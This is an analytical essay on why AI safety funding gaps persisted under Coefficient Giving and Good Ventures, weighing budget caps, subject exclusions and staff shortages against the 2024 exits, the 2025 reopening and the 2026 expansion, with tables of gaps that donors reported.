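Outsiders cannot see Coefficient Giving's hiring and rejection records, so their best test is how AI funding responded when the funder changed its rules or budget. That has happened three times. Good Ventures left several subareas in June 2024, partly reopened some in October 2025, and began giving far more to most of its causes in 2026. A cap, an exclusion and a shortage of staff should each have led to a different response.

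| Cause | Projects that go short | If the total budget grows | If the funder lifts a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-cause cap | the weakest of the good projects, on every subject | AI funding grows in step and the shortage eases across the field | the readmitted subject gains money and other AI subjects lose it |
| Subarea exclusion | projects on one subject, including the best | these projects still get nothing | the subject gains money quickly, if people are ready to do the work |
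| Capacity limit | small, new or unfamiliar projects that take many hours to check | spending rises only as staff join or grants get larger | little changes until someone has time for the subject |

A funder that underrates a field would look much like one that lacks staff, because either one's spending can jump while AI's share of the budget stays the same.

### What happened after each change

The 2024 exits are consistent with Good Ventures refusing to fund certain subjects. It planned to increase giving in its existing areas, so a smaller budget did not force it to drop its weakest projects. It left whole subjects at once and kept the money in the same focus areas. But technical safety research was also short of money that year, and Good Ventures had not left that field, so the exits can't explain every gap.

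The 2025 reopening is a weaker test. If the refusal had been the main obstacle to research on digital minds, the field should have grown soon after Good Ventures lifted it. But by then other donors had started their own programme, and the field was mainly short of people. In right-leaning policy, the refusal was only partly gone. A day after the reopening, Coefficient Giving still used conservative AI policy groups as its example of promising work that might not suit Good Ventures. Under a binding cap, the readmitted subjects should also have taken money from the rest of AI safety, but AI spending was growing too fast for anyone to notice such a shift.

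The 2026 expansion is more informative. AI and health spending grew together, which is consistent with AI having a fixed share. In 2025, the $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding was about 35% of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed. For 2026, over $1 billion for AI, $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations and $150 million for biosecurity add up to more than $2.1 billion. If spending on everything else stays at its 2025 level of roughly $480 million, AI's share will be about 38%. If that spending doubles, AI's share will be about 32%.

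AI's share therefore seems to have stayed near a third, as it would under a cap. It could also have stayed there because the funder was expanding everything as fast as it could, and the figures are too rough to detect a small change. Coefficient Giving named staff time as its main constraint on AI work, which is better evidence against a binding cap in 2026. As late as March, it had written that funding "falls well short of the opportunity set" across its focus areas. Money may have been the tighter limit until the middle of the year, although the March statement covered every cause and may not have been true of AI.

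The growth in very large grants is also consistent with a shortage of staff. Small projects may have benefited less, and Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. A funder short of staff would do this, but so would one that requires proposals to be more than good.

The expansion did not obviously help Lightcone, which in June 2026 was still about half a million dollars short of what it needed for normal operations. A tight budget can hardly explain such a small gap in a year of expansion. An exclusion can explain it, and so could a judgement that Lightcone would gain little from more money, but Open Philanthropy never made that judgement.

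### How much money the exits moved

Good Ventures said that the sub-causes it withdrew from made up less than 10% of any one focus area. If that limit applies to the $168 million committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, direct withdrawals from AI work were less than about $17 million a year. Technical safety research alone, which Good Ventures had never excluded, gained $111 million the following year.

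These two figures do not cover the same work. Good Ventures did not say how it had defined its focus areas, and some of its grants to rationalist institutions may have come from a budget outside the $168 million. That total may leave out policy grants and include money from other donors. Some refusals of right-leaning work may have come before the exits. The 10% also leaves out subjects that Good Ventures declined to enter, as it mostly did with digital minds.

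Even so, different categories are unlikely to reverse the comparison. Withdrawals of less than 10% could have reached $111 million only if the AI focus area had a budget of over $1.1 billion, which is more than Good Ventures gave to all its causes that year. Exits from every cause together came to less than 5% of annual grantmaking, or less than $30 million on a budget of roughly $600 million, and some of that was for shrimp, insects and wild animals.

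Slow hiring and low expectations held back less than the full $111 million in 2024, because some of the projects did not exist yet and better AI models made others more useful in 2025 than they would have been a year earlier. But if just 15% of the money went to projects that were already worth funding in 2024, the delay held back as much money as the exits could have removed.

Measuring gaps in dollars may also understate the harm to a small field. A field that loses $2 million of its $2.5 million keeps a fifth of its funding. Under Open Philanthropy's usual assumption, its next dollar then does five times as much good. Taking the same $2 million from technical safety's $46 million would raise the value of its next dollar by about 5%. The small field may also lose the few people who know the subject, and they may not return when funding is restored.

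Coefficient Giving estimates that it could offer outside donors AI grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones. If the abandoned AI work was that good, $17 million of it was worth $34–85 million of marginal grants. If half of the extra technical projects were ready in 2024, the delay held back about $55 million, so either loss could be the larger one. This rough comparison assumes that the delayed projects were only as good as marginal ones, when many were probably better, and it uses the highest possible figure for the exits. Slow hiring and low expectations therefore probably held back much more money than the exits did, but the difference in good done may be much smaller.

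### Gaps that other people reported

Spending totals can't show which projects went without money, but other donors and grantees have named some. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) rated organisations by how much more funding they could use, based largely on two rounds of evaluating applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He ranked Lightcone first and thought it could use well over $2 million.

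In 2021, Mowshowitz struggled to find applications worth funding. By 2024 they were plentiful, and in 2025 many good applicants were starting to need more money than the fund could give. So a general shortage of projects is a poor explanation for the later gaps, though particular kinds of work, such as treaty verification, could still lack applicants.

In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Todd had earlier listed gaps among individuals, urgent projects and new organisations needing less than $250,000. Todd thought Open Philanthropy could easily miss these because it was large and short of staff. Gaps remained even though the Survival and Flourishing Fund had just given over $19 million, exceeding its target of $5–15 million.

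The Survival and Flourishing Fund was short of time as well as money. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, after the fund's 2026 round, that there were far more good options than the fund could pay for. Evaluators were supposed to spend about 30 hours on over 200 applications that remained after an initial filter, or about nine minutes on each. Mowshowitz spent much longer and still felt "starved for time".

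Another donor's list, *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), argues that policy and advocacy are much more neglected than technical research. The donor wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe, and favours groups that work towards one. These include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches how to enforce a ban, and ControlAI, which campaigns for one. The donor also likes Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers.

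The table below sorts the main gaps by the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the funder has said that it refuses this kind of work, the cause is an exclusion.
2. If the law or a group's need for varied donors limits whose money it can use, the cause is a donor restriction.
3. If the funder supports this kind of work but was slow, short of staff or too pessimistic, the cause is capacity or misjudged returns.
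4. If good projects on many subjects failed because the AI money ran out while staff had time to spare, the cause is a cap.
5. If none of these fits, the cause is unclear.

| Gap | Reported by | Likely cause | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds research | Rethink Priorities | exclusion, lifted in 2025 | few researchers were available |
| LessWrong and Lightcone's other work | Mowshowitz | exclusion | nobody finished assessing what more money would achieve |
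| Conservative AI policy groups | Coefficient Giving | exclusion, partly lifted | strong proposals were rare |
| Programmes for teenagers | Leaf | exclusion by Open Philanthropy | the rule was about age, not subject |
| Technical safety research in 2024 | Coefficient Giving | capacity and misjudged returns | some projects did not exist yet |
| New groups needing under $250,000 | Todd | capacity | some may fall below the bar |
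| Americans for Responsible Innovation's PAC | *Where I Am Donating in 2025* | donor restriction | the wider organisation may be well funded |
| Policy groups that need varied donors | Coefficient Giving | donor restriction | overlaps with the refusal of conservative groups |
| PauseAI US and ControlAI | *Where I Am Donating in 2025* | unclear | legal limits, doubts about a pause or aversion to controversy |
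| MIRI and Palisade | *Where I Am Donating in 2025* | unclear | neither list gives a funder's reasons |
| Making AI better for animals | *Where I Am Donating in 2025* | unclear | may fall between the AI and animal budgets |

Exclusions account for four of the eleven gaps and a cap for none, but these counts are a poor guide to how much each mattered. Technical safety is only one of the eleven, yet it involved far more money than most of the others. People also write lists of gaps for donors who want to fund what Good Ventures does not, so the lists probably overrepresent exclusions. Mowshowitz, for example, gave low priority to training programmes because others would probably support them.

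Applicants may also mistake a cap for a high bar, and so would not report the cap. Coefficient Giving lists the low total funding for AI safety among its reasons to seek more donors. A cap could explain the low total, but so could every other cause in the table.

### The doubtful cases

Lightcone is the hardest exclusion to classify. When Habryka announced the funding platform *Lightcone Commons* in 2026, he tentatively listed Moskovitz for about $5 million in the first round and $10 million over the first year if that round went well. Habryka's team runs the platform and charges a 3% fee, so it would earn up to $150,000 from $5 million in grants. Moskovitz's participation would be odd if he refused all dealings with Lightcone. But funders keep full control of their own money, so he could use the platform without supporting LessWrong or any other rationalist project.

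Outside donors have fully funded at least one group with close ties to Lightcone. Mowshowitz wrote that the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, needed no more money for the time being, thanks to private donations and a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

The refusal to fund conservative groups seems to have been narrower than a general rule against them. A participant in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* noted that in 2021 Open Philanthropy supported criminal justice work at the American Conservative Union, which runs the conservative conference CPAC. Another participant had a language model search Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants and concluded that no public grant clearly went to a right-leaning American group. The method was crude, since the model apparently counted animal advocacy and global health as left-wing. The two comments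 suggest that the funder had become more reluctant or that it treated AI policy differently.

The gap at Americans for Responsible Innovation would exist even if Moskovitz wanted to fill it. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* reports that someone there said its best opportunities depended on small donors because the law caps donations to its PAC. Under that cap, Moskovitz could not replace hundreds of people who each give the maximum.

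PauseAI US and ControlAI could fit in several rows. Both do political work, which foundations find hard to fund, and both want a pause in AI development, which many funders consider unrealistic or too controversial. The donor agrees that a pause is unlikely to work but considers it the least bad plan. A funder with more faith in technical research could reject both groups on the merits, and their lack of funding would then not strictly be a gap.

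Of the gaps on these lists, the one in work on making AI better for animals may come closest to being caused by dividing money between causes. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* supposes a 20% chance that an AI aligned with human wishes would still be bad for animals. The field gets much less than 20% as much money as AI safety, so the next dollar there might do more good, though the donor still chose to give to AI risk. A funder's AI and animal welfare teams might each leave such work to the other, but nobody has reported this happening.

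Several of these gaps are small compared with the sums that other wealthy donors could give. Habryka says in the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that the gaps persist because donors struggle to find people they trust to spend their money. He also thought the Survival and Flourishing Fund had been too averse to risk. Pooled funds can help with some of these problems. Longview says in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that its fund can respond to urgent opportunities within days.

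### How the causes affect one another

The effect of refusing a subject depends on what else limits spending. Suppose a funder has $100 million for AI and refuses a subject that would have received $10 million. If the $100 million cap is what limits spending, the other AI subjects get the extra $10 million, and they lose it if the funder lifts the refusal. If staff time is the limit, the $10 million may go unspent, unless the staff who would have handled the refused subject can find other grants to make. Outsiders could therefore mistake the results of a refusal for generosity towards the remaining subjects or for a shortage of staff.

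A tight cap on AI spending can also make a funder more selective about controversial work. For example, a project might do 16 units of good per dollar, from which the funder subtracts 4 for the stress and bad publicity it expects. The remaining 12 would be enough if the funder required 10. If the cap forces the funder to require 14 from AI projects, it will reject this one but still fund an uncontroversial one that does 15. The applicant may conclude that the funder has banned the subject, when a larger AI budget would be enough to get the project funded.

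This probably does not explain the 2024 exits, because Good Ventures was planning to give more. In the forum discussion of the Good Ventures announcement, Moskovitz instead described a shortage of time and energy. Money had come to feel nearly unlimited, and he and his colleagues had expanded as if their time and energy were too. He added that AI safety deserved more of their time and energy "in this period of time", so he was giving up some kinds of AI work partly to concentrate on the rest.

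More money could therefore lead to more exclusions if it draws the funder into more subjects than its leaders can follow. The 2025 reopening is evidence against this, since Good Ventures became more flexible as its giving grew. By then, Coefficient Giving also had more outside donors, who could share the responsibility. But Berger warned in Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter that working with more donors also creates a temptation to be cautious. An adviser with many donors may hesitate over a project that would embarrass any one of them.

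Exclusions can also widen gaps in work that Good Ventures is willing to fund. When a grantee limits its reliance on Good Ventures, each dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give roughly one more. An outside donor's $1 million gift to such a group may therefore lead to $2 million of work. If the donor gives to an excluded group instead, the gift funds only $1 million of work, and the first group loses both the gift and the matching million.
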